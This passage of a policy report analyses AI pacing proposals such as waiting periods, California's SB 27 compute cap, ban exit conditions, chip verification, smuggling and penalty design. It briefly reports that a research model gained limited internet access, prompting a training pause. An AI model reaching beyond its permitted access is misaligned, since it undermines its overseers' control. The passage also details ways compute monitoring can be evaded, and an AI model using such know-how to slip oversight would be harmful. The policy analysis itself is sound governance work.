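| 75 days | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The last column shows why a waiting period appeals to people who fear runaway progress. If AI shortened a generation to 30 days, a 75-day wait would remove most of the gain. A company that could do nothing during the wait would get through at most 4.9 generations a year, however short they became. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The limit is weaker if training can overlap with the wait, because a company could use its latest permitted model to train several new ones in a row, though the permitted model would fall further behind each time.

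The effect is also modest in more elaborate forecasts, and it grows as AI takes over more of the research. In the table below, the estimated delay to superintelligence comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the estimates for the other milestones are Lifland's medians.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
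|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | – |

The two sets of figures agree well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they do not confirm each other. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

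On these estimates, the legal wait would provide about a third of the year that Amodei described as the minimum useful delay. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not produce a delay of a year or two. Their conclusion is fair for the waiting period, but the fifth principle could add a delay of any length if officials used it. The 14-day version is harder to defend as anything more than practice. Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop altogether, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six more generations would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Even with no overlap, six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days.

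### California's SB 27

SB 27 combines a waiting period with a cap on research compute. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) gives a reason for using both: a cap slows research immediately, while a wait has more effect in the long run. The bill would apply both from 1 April 2027, but it leaves the length of the wait and the percentage for the cap blank.

According to Lifland and colleagues, the rules cover a "very large frontier developer", which has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past twelve months, including compute and staff pay. The waiting period runs from the developer's last change to the model's weights. Any further training restarts it, which addresses the problem of small updates. During the waiting period, the developer may keep training the model, evaluate it, sell access to it and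 use it for safety and security work. It may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve its architectures or training processes.

The cap could have a larger effect than the wait. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the runaway stage of recursive self-improvement, by a year. In their example of a looser limit, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%. The share for customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%.

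A cap on the share of compute used for research allows more research compute as a company buys more chips. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3, but if the company's total compute doubles every year, its research compute returns to the old amount in about two years. The company would still be far behind where it would have been without the cap.

What the company does with the compute it takes away from research also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that can take compute for safety from either customers or capability research. Taking compute from customers early on cuts the chance of catastrophe to 51% if it is 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it is 25%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. This suggests a minimum amount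 of compute for safety research might achieve most of what a cap is meant to achieve. But the model assumes that more compute reliably produces more safety knowledge, which many supporters of a slowdown doubt.

A minimum for safety research would need a way to stop companies from counting capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would have companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. Auditors would then check only whether a company had published the work, and companies would have little reason to count valuable capability research as safety research, because they would have to share it with rivals.

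SB 27 sets fixed limits and lets an agency add to them. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could slow AI progress in further ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

### Weaknesses in the bill

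Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and think that, quite optimistically, it might slow AI development by a year or so. Besides the exemption for models below 10²⁵ FLOP, their main worry is that the slowdown will be too small and come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a median forecast of May 2027 for AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and his co-authors expect it later that year. If he is right, the rules would start in April 2027, about a month before they were most needed. Even an April start is ambitious, because an ordinary California statute takes effect the following January. Starting in April would require an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

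The exemption affects which companies are covered as well as which models. Only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts towards the $1 billion, so a company that moved its research to smaller models might avoid the cap entirely.

The bill also lets each developer choose how to count operations, its measure of compute. Suppose a company has two types of chip, 100 of each, that are equally useful for its research, and its method counts twice as many operations for the second type. The company could run research on 45 chips of the first type and report 45 out of 300, or 15%, when the true share is 22.5%.

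Another gap is that a start-up could buy access to a new model on the day of its release and use it for AI research with no wait, and the work would not count towards the developer's cap. The analysts worry that the results would reach the developer. They suggest that the wait may need a more detailed definition before anyone can enforce it, and they think the civil penalties may be too weak. Developers would have to publish regular reports on how they use their compute, but independent checks on those reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts.

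Some people who support the goal have doubts about the method. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He says he would not have endorsed a bill like it a year ago, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about limiting research to a fraction of compute.

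California legislators introduced alternatives on the same day. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. It appears to be Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, which Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes as a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement. A third bill, AB 1, would let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

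Congress could override all three. According to Newsweek, the draft Great American AI Act would have displaced state laws on AI model development for three years. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed.

### Who decides that a ban can end

The best-known conditions for lifting a ban come from the Statement on Superintelligence, which the American non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

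The statement does not specify who would certify that either condition had been met. A government could survey experts, but the result would depend heavily on whom it asked and what majority it required. If it surveyed 1,000 AI researchers and 150 of them believed that no evidence could ever show a superintelligence to be controllable, at most 85% could agree, so a 90% threshold would be impossible to meet but an 80% threshold could be met. Many of the best-informed experts would also work for companies that wanted the ban lifted.

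The ban itself would make consensus harder, since scientists would have to agree about systems that nobody was allowed to build. Their evidence would come from weaker models and from theory. That might be enough if someone found a method they could prove safe for systems of any capability. Otherwise, the government would probably have to let researchers approach superintelligence in small steps, and decide at each step whether the evidence justified another. Amodei already believes that companies can build AI safely, while Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown.

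Public support is easier to certify because democracies have established ways to measure it, such as a referendum or a legislative vote to repeal the ban. Opinion polls would be a poor substitute, since answers change with the wording of the question. For an international ban, one country's vote would not be enough to establish public support.

The Sanders–Casar bill sets a more practical condition for lifting its pause, which is that a Department of Artificial Intelligence be fully staffed and have clear rules. A government could meet that condition without learning anything about whether advanced AI is safe. It could also fail to meet it for reasons unrelated to safety. The Federal Election Commission had too few members to make official decisions for most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020, because the president and the Senate had not filled its vacant seats. A president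 could leave posts in the new department empty to prolong the AI pause, or fill them with opponents of regulation to end it.

A ban with an expiry date can end without anyone certifying that the conditions for lifting it have been met. Companies also know how long they have to wait and can plan to resume the same work as soon as the ban ends. Whether lawmakers renew the ban depends on politics. Congress let the 1994 assault weapons ban lapse after ten years, but it renewed some temporary surveillance powers in the Patriot Act several times before they expired in 2020. Neither expiry date was evidence that the original danger had passed.

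| Exit condition | Who certifies it | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | The ban continues |
| A staffed department with clear rules | Probably the department or the president | The pause continues |
| An expiry date | Nobody needs to | The restriction ends |

What happens to a ban when the legislature doesn't act may matter more than the wording of the condition for lifting it, because legislatures often fail to decide. If a mistaken restart could be irreversible, the restriction should continue by default. But a ban that continues by default gives officials little reason to review it. A law could set a date by which the legislature must vote on a report from a named scientific body, and keep the ban in force until it votes. Opponents would then get a regular chance to end the ban, and it would not lapse just because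 the legislature failed to act.

### Computing power stockpiled during a pause

A pause on training does not stop companies from buying chips, and it may not stop them from finding better methods. Suppose a two-year pause applies only to large training runs. If a company doubles its chips each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the company ends the pause with four times the chips and methods nine times as efficient. Its first new model can then have 36 times the effective compute of its last one.

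Without the pause, the company would have reached the same point through about six 120-day generations, each with 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before. Its staff could have tested each model and fixed any problems they found before building the next. After the pause, they would face a single jump, which could leave the world worse prepared unless researchers had used the two years well.

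The jump might well be smaller. Companies buy chips to make money, and they might buy fewer with no new models to sell. A ban on research would also hold back the ninefold gain from better methods, as far as anyone could enforce it. But investors who expected the pause to end on a known date would have a reason to keep funding data centres.

A cap on research compute carries a similar risk. A company that had kept research at 15% of its compute could go back to 64% on the day the cap ended, increasing its research compute about fourfold without buying any new chips.

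Governments could avoid a sudden jump by lifting the limit gradually. If the largest permitted run started at its old size and doubled every three months, counting gains from both chips and methods, companies would need about fifteen months to use the full 36-fold increase. Officials could stop the increases if tests found something alarming. But they would have to exercise judgement throughout the fifteen months, and avoiding that is the main attraction of a fixed expiry date.

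The jump would also favour whoever owned the most chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one and argues that more compute increasingly means faster research, because a company can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. That might reassure American officials, but it would give Chinese officials a reason to refuse any pause that simply ended on a set date.

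### Voluntary pauses

A leading AI company can stop some of its most important work and start again, as OpenAI did in 2026. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). The company then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

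This is good evidence that a short pause is technically possible and that a company can use one to fix a specific fault. It is weaker evidence about a long pause. The September stoppage lasted eleven days, and OpenAI itself decided what had gone wrong, what would count as a repair and when to resume. There is no comparable repair that would end a pause meant to last until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe.

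Anthropic's steps show that a company will accept some setbacks without an emergency. Parekh reports that, besides delaying its training run, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Investors did not seem alarmed. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though other factors could explain the rise.

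Anthropic's voluntary 14-day pause is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. A law would make rivals wait too, so a company could probably bear a longer pause under a binding rule than it would adopt voluntarily. A voluntary pause also doesn't show whether a company that disagreed with a binding rule would obey it.

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories did not ask for an immediate pause or agree on a design. Their request implies they thought the tools did not yet exist. The AI Futures Project disagreed a week later, arguing that the government could already slow American companies with little setup time, though a slowdown would work better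 and cost less with preparation.

On 3 September, the legislators behind the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois called on AI companies to negotiate together a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They turned to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and they said the framework should not replace legislation.

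Such an agreement would avoid the weakness of acting alone, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. A company could also leave a voluntary agreement at the moment it mattered most, when one more training run might put it well ahead of the others.

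## How compliance can be verified

In September, state legislators called for a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. How hard a rule is to verify depends mostly on what it requires an inspector to establish.

Compliance is easiest to verify when a company declares a training run at a known data centre and says it stayed under a computing cap. An inspector can count the chips, find out how long they ran and calculate the most computation they could have done. It is harder to establish that no large run took place anywhere in a country, because inspectors must repeat this check at every known data centre and also look for hidden ones. Their search is easier because a large run usually needs thousands of chips and megawatts of electricity.

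A waiting period is harder still to verify, because the forbidden act, asking a new model for help with research, takes little computing power and looks much like any other use of the model. But inspectors know which company and which model to watch, and complete logs would settle most disputes. Logs cannot show whether a risk assessment was honest, because that depends on what the staff knew and what they left out. It is hardest to establish that nobody did a certain kind of research, because anyone with a few chips might have done it and inspectors would not know whom to watch.

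*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions: whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work complied with the rules, whether anyone used a known data centre for undeclared work, and whether anyone has an undeclared data centre. A violator will cheat wherever the checks are weakest, so even perfect answers to three of these questions are of little use if inspectors cannot answer the fourth.

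### The size of a forbidden training run

In a real training run, an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. So

chip-days = total FLOP ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹)

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, which 3,000 chips would complete in about 96 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a tenth as many chip-days, so 300 chips would complete it in the same time. Each chip needs roughly a kilowatt, including cooling and other equipment.

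| Training run | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 96 days | Power | Data centres at least that large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | 30,000 | 30 MW | About 300 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 | 3,000 | 3 MW | About 1,600 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29,000 | 300 | 0.3 MW | About 8,000 |
| 10²² FLOP | 290 | 3 | 3 kW | Too many to count |

The last column is a rough projection from two ranges that *How to Catch a GPU* takes from a 2023 survey: 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Many of these buildings contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to confirm that. On these figures, cutting the cap to a tenth means watching about five times as many sites, which can be a tenth of the size.

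Smaller sites are also much harder to find. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records have similar limits. Smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw nearly constant power, as data centres do, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip site.

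The 3-megawatt site in the table is therefore too small for satellites to find reliably. A developer who spread a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over a year would need only about 800 chips. A year-long run needs a 10,000-chip site only if it exceeds about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that threshold will rise as chips do more work per watt. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis of public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

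Developers can also spread work across many sites. Thirty sites with 100 chips each would together match the 3,000-chip site, and none would stand out in overhead imagery. Coordinating them loses some efficiency, but a treaty should not depend on that loss staying large.

### Shavit's proposal

Most current thinking on verification builds on a scheme that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out at Harvard. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) It has three parts:

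- At random moments, the chip's built-in software records a digital fingerprint of the piece of the model in its memory.
- The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors test whether that transcript could have produced the fingerprints, without seeing the developer's secrets.
- Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

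Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because one fingerprint from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. If every chip in the run holds a fingerprint, then

chance of missing the run = (1 − share of chips used)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of chips inspected. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 3,000 of them for a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspecting 76 chips at random gives a 90% chance of catching it. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and the company uses 300 chips, inspectors have to examine 767.

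Shavit estimated that a worldwide system for verifying training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would need 232 inspectors, assuming 10 million chips and 1,000 inspections per person each year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had about 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has about 20 million leading AI chips. If they are as fast as Shavit assumed, the same system would need about 470 inspectors, or 4,700 for runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, and governments could easily afford either number.

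The technology is the larger obstacle. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. The built-in software also cannot easily distinguish training a language model from simulating the climate, so Shavit would exempt some chips until someone solves that problem. The scheme does not cover small training runs or copies of a finished model.

### The available methods

Later studies have developed parts of Shavit's scheme and added methods that do not rely on the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that many of these methods would also work for domestic regulation.

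| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What a rival could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Missing or resold chips | Chips that never entered it | Who owns how many chips, and where | No central registry in the US |
| Location check | A chip far from its declared site | Chips in transit; who is using them | Location | Prototype |
| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Small sites; what the chips are doing | Size and rough level of activity | In use |
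| Logs kept by the chip | Which models it trained or ran | Work on chips with broken security | Little, if the security holds | Not secure enough |
| Network taps and power sensors | Work that differs from the declaration | Work small enough to fit in the margin of error | Trade secrets, without strong safeguards | Research stage |
| Workload classification | Some training passed off as customer use | The purpose of the work | Broad type of work | Usable as a supplement |
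| On-site inspection | Missing, fake or extra chips | Activity between visits | Equipment and layout | Ready, but labour-intensive |
| Embedded evaluators | Misleading reports and undeclared uses | Whatever staff hide from them | Nearly everything | Ready within one country |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that many people know about | Small, loyal groups | Whatever staff mention | Ready |
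| Intelligence agencies | Secret sites and projects | Well-hidden projects | Whatever the spies obtain | In use |

### Registries, location checks and smuggled chips

American export controls provide the best test so far of whether a government can keep track of chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses what the United States could introduce within about a year. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls has no central registry of who owns each chip. It sees export filings, but these record shipments, not where the chips are now.

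One way to keep a registry accurate is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in China. A late answer proves little, because ordinary congestion also causes delay. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own version. The Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

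The bureau could also pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy. If an owner had sold 5% of its chips to a forbidden buyer and could not get them back in time, 59 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the sold chips. This would not disrupt data centres much, since they already replace faulty chips.

Site visits can fail to detect smuggling. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already been moved. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Reading the labels alone would not expose such replicas, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend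 checking that the equipment works.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told senators that Nvidia had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

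The testimony confirms that the gap exists but not how large it is. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, looks at what the hearing left unanswered. *How to Catch a GPU* gives a rough upper limit. Of the 20.2 million leading AI chips, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to their owners. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Most of those may be in ordinary businesses, but 3,000 chips, enough for the 96-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP, are only 0.3% of a million. A registry started tomorrow would include such chips only if their owners came forward or inspectors found them.

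A prohibited customer can also use a chip in a permitted country remotely, which a location check would not detect. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers use chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. Detecting this requires checking who rents the computing power, but customers can hide behind shell companies.

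### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are computing. The most direct evidence comes from the chips' own logs, as in Shavit's scheme, but these are hard to secure because the owner has unlimited physical access to the chips and may be a government with skilled hackers. Baker and colleagues point to hardware's poor security record. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules. Manufacturers cannot fix many hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

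Separate devices avoid some of this trouble. A network tap records a sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the declared work should produce. Both sides can examine the device's design and manufacture before installing it. But engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced parts of a cluster to record all the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture traffic in a way both sides could trust, but the design is still schematic.

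Power sensors are simpler and less precise. If inspectors can account for the electricity used by a site with 100,000 chips to within 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 58 days, while a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take them about 16 years. Sensors of this accuracy could therefore help enforce a very high cap at a large site, but not a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP.

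Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it and comparing the results. The developer would not want a rival government to see its model or data, so Baker and colleagues suggest running these tests on a small, isolated cluster. The inspectors would supply and guard the chips, while the developer would control what left the room and allow out only a short result such as "pass" or "fail".

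In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. The estimate is encouraging for a treaty in the 2030s, but one signed next year would have to rely on cruder methods, such as switching off chips that inspectors cannot monitor.

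Workload classification, one of those cruder methods, uses software to guess whether a chip is training a model or serving customers, since the two often produce different patterns of power and memory use. The guess is less reliable for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers. Classification also cannot show why someone is doing the work. Under a cap on research compute like SB 27's, an experiment to make a model more honest may produce the same sensor readings as one to make it more capable.

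Military data centres are also politically difficult to inspect, because a government that uses AI to plan operations or read intercepted messages will not let a rival's inspectors examine the work. Harack and colleagues hope that sealed devices could check such sites without exposing secrets, though they expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of effort. Exempting military sites would be an easy compromise, but it could undo the agreement, because an army with 1% of the world's 20 million leading AI chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

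### Checks inside a company

A domestic regulator can verify compliance more easily than a rival country can, because it can demand records and enter the lab. It needs that access to check whether a lab has observed a waiting period. Training logs show when the wait began, but inspectors also have to know what the staff asked the model to do during it.

Software could screen every request to a model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that many companies already screen for forbidden uses, so adding AI research to the list would be a small step. Proving to outsiders that the screening covers every copy of the model would be much harder. The software would also raise many false alarms. Suppose staff send a new model 10 million requests during the wait, and 1,000 of them break the rule. Software that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of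 everything else would flag about 101,000 requests, of which only 900 would be violations. Inspectors would have to separate the violations from the rest, and many of the wrongly flagged requests would be permitted safety research that closely resembles the forbidden kind.

Embedded evaluators could help because they attend meetings and read internal messages, so they know what the company's teams are working on and are much more likely to notice when a team suddenly solves a problem with the new model's help. The United States has used a similar method since 1978, keeping full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Embedded evaluators also learn most of the company's secrets. That is acceptable when they work for a national regulator, but it would be very hard to persuade China or the United States to accept them as part of a treaty.

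Evaluators are also the best available check on a risk assessment. They can repeat the company's tests, read earlier drafts and ask employees what they would have written. METR did this on a small scale when it compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's report. A regulator could also require several employees from different departments to sign a statement that the assessment leaves out nothing important, much as American chief executives must certify their companies' accounts. Signatures are easy to collect but do little to stop a company determined to lie.

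*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level adds short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring to catch active deception, but the scale's creators call its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Even with good access, an evaluator today can therefore catch a careless or mildly misleading company more easily than one organized to deceive.

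### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom could report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94%, compared with just under 10% for a group of ten.

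People working on a secret project don't decide independently whether to report it, and a government running one would choose loyal staff and watch them. Whistleblowing is still among the best verification methods available now because it needs no new technology and can expose cheating on almost any rule, including tampering with chips or sensors. Rewards help, and the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI regulator could copy this programme, though an informant in an authoritarian country would also need a safe way to get their family out.

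Interviews work on people who would not volunteer information but might contradict one another. They are cheap and ready to use, but inspectors cannot reliably tell when someone is lying. Polygraphs would not fix this, because scientists have not established that they work as screening tools.

Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites without the host country's permission. They might notice that a front company is buying cooling equipment. They are less useful for finding out what a known data centre is computing. They may also be unable to show other countries their evidence without exposing how they got it, so an agency might be sure of a violation but fail to convince an international body.

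If AI takes over the research, data centres will still need builders, electricians and managers, but those people may not know what the chips are for.

### Checking that nobody did the research

Scher's paper lists 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research. It draws on a study in which Peter Barnett, his colleague at MIRI, examined the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP, to develop around half of these methods. At the speed used above, eight chips would do that much computation in less than four days. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of this size.

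The other half of the methods needed more computing power, and industry researchers say that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher therefore considers it especially valuable to review the code of larger runs, as the MIRI draft requires. AI systems could do much of the reading and report only whether the code broke a rule, so inspectors would not learn the company's secrets. But a developer might disguise the code, and inspectors would need to be sure that the reviewing system had seen all of it.

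Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that their declared training does not explain. If a model that should be no better than last year's is much better, someone has probably used a better method. Scientists cannot predict a model's abilities precisely enough for such a result to prove a violation, but it would be a good reason to investigate.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because the same chips could run automated researchers and test their ideas. He is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban, and his uncertainty seems justified.

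### Whether a ban is easier to check than regulation

A flat ban looks easier to verify than a list of conditions, but this depends on the subject of the rule.

| Subject of the rule | What inspectors must establish under a ban | What they must establish under regulation | Easier to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Nobody did one | Nobody did one without permission, and every permitted run met its conditions | Ban |
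| A model's dangerous abilities | No model has them | Every covered model has adequate safeguards | Neither, since both depend on model tests |
| Use of a new model for research | The company never does it | The company does not do it during the wait | Ban, slightly |
| New research methods | Nobody anywhere worked on them | Known companies reported their work honestly | Regulation |

For large training runs, a ban is easier to verify than licensing. Both require the same search for hidden chips, but under a ban, inspectors only need to find a run above the limit to prove a violation. Under licensing, they also have to find out whether the developer used the approved data and kept up the promised safeguards, and rival governments could keep arguing about whether those safeguards were good enough.

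Bans are less easy to verify if people may keep using their chips for other things. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, companies could still run existing models and train small ones, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work at every large site. A ban that required every AI chip to be switched off would be far easier to check, but would also end the ordinary uses of AI that most supporters of a ban want to keep.

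Developers also have more reason to cooperate with licensing than with a ban. Their cooperation matters more for training runs near 10²⁴ FLOP than for very large ones, which inspectors might find anyway.

Some regulation, such as a duty to publish a safety framework, is easy to verify mainly because it requires so little.

A ban on research into ideas is harder to verify than a reporting rule for known companies. The reporting rule covers a few organizations that regulators can visit, while the ban has to cover everyone with eight chips, and no inspector can establish that all of them obeyed. A ban might still greatly reduce research, because most scientists and investors obey the law even when nobody is watching. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. That might satisfy a government worried mainly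 about its own companies, but not one worried about a secret project in a rival country, because the people still working could be the ones it fears.

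## Penalties and competition between countries

Catching a violator does little good if the violator still comes out ahead. The economist Gary Becker put the point in a simple form in 1968. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

The chance of detection has to include the chance of winning the case. If inspectors find half of all violations and prosecutors win 80% of the resulting cases, the combined chance is 40%.

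### A $5 billion temptation

Suppose a company has $40 billion in annual revenue and investors value it at $500 billion. It expects to make $5 billion from a model that the law forbids, and sees a 50% chance that the government will catch and punish it. To deter the company, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion. The table applies the highest fines in three existing laws to this company, followed by dissolution. None of the three laws forbids building such a model, so the table shows what would happen if a ban carried the same fines.

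| Penalty | Most the company could lose | Expected cost at 50% | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: up to $1 million per violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| RAISE Act: up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million | $1.5 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models: 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion | Even certainty is not enough |
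| EU AI Act, prohibited practices: 7% of worldwide revenue or €35 million, whichever is higher | $2.8 billion | $1.4 billion | Even certainty is not enough |
| Dissolution | $500 billion | $250 billion | 1% |

A prosecutor could allege several violations, but at SB 53's rate of $1 million each, it would take 10,000 of them to reach $10 billion. The American fines are better suited to their real purpose of getting developers to publish safety reports. Publishing a report probably costs a large developer less than $1 million, so the developer has little reason to risk the fine.

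Officials can also take away the gain. If they stop the model before it has earned anything, a company that they catch loses the $5 billion as well as paying the fine. Breaking the rule then pays only if

(1 − p) × gain > p × fine

where *p* is the chance of detection. With the EU's 7% fine, the violation stops being worthwhile once *p* exceeds 64%. With SB 53's fine, *p* would have to exceed 99.98%. So stopping the model helps a great deal, but a large fine is still necessary to offset the cases that officials miss.

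### Penalties that are too small or too large to work

A small fine can even encourage the conduct it punishes. In a study published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini persuaded six Israeli day-care centres to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for the extra time. The number of late collections stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

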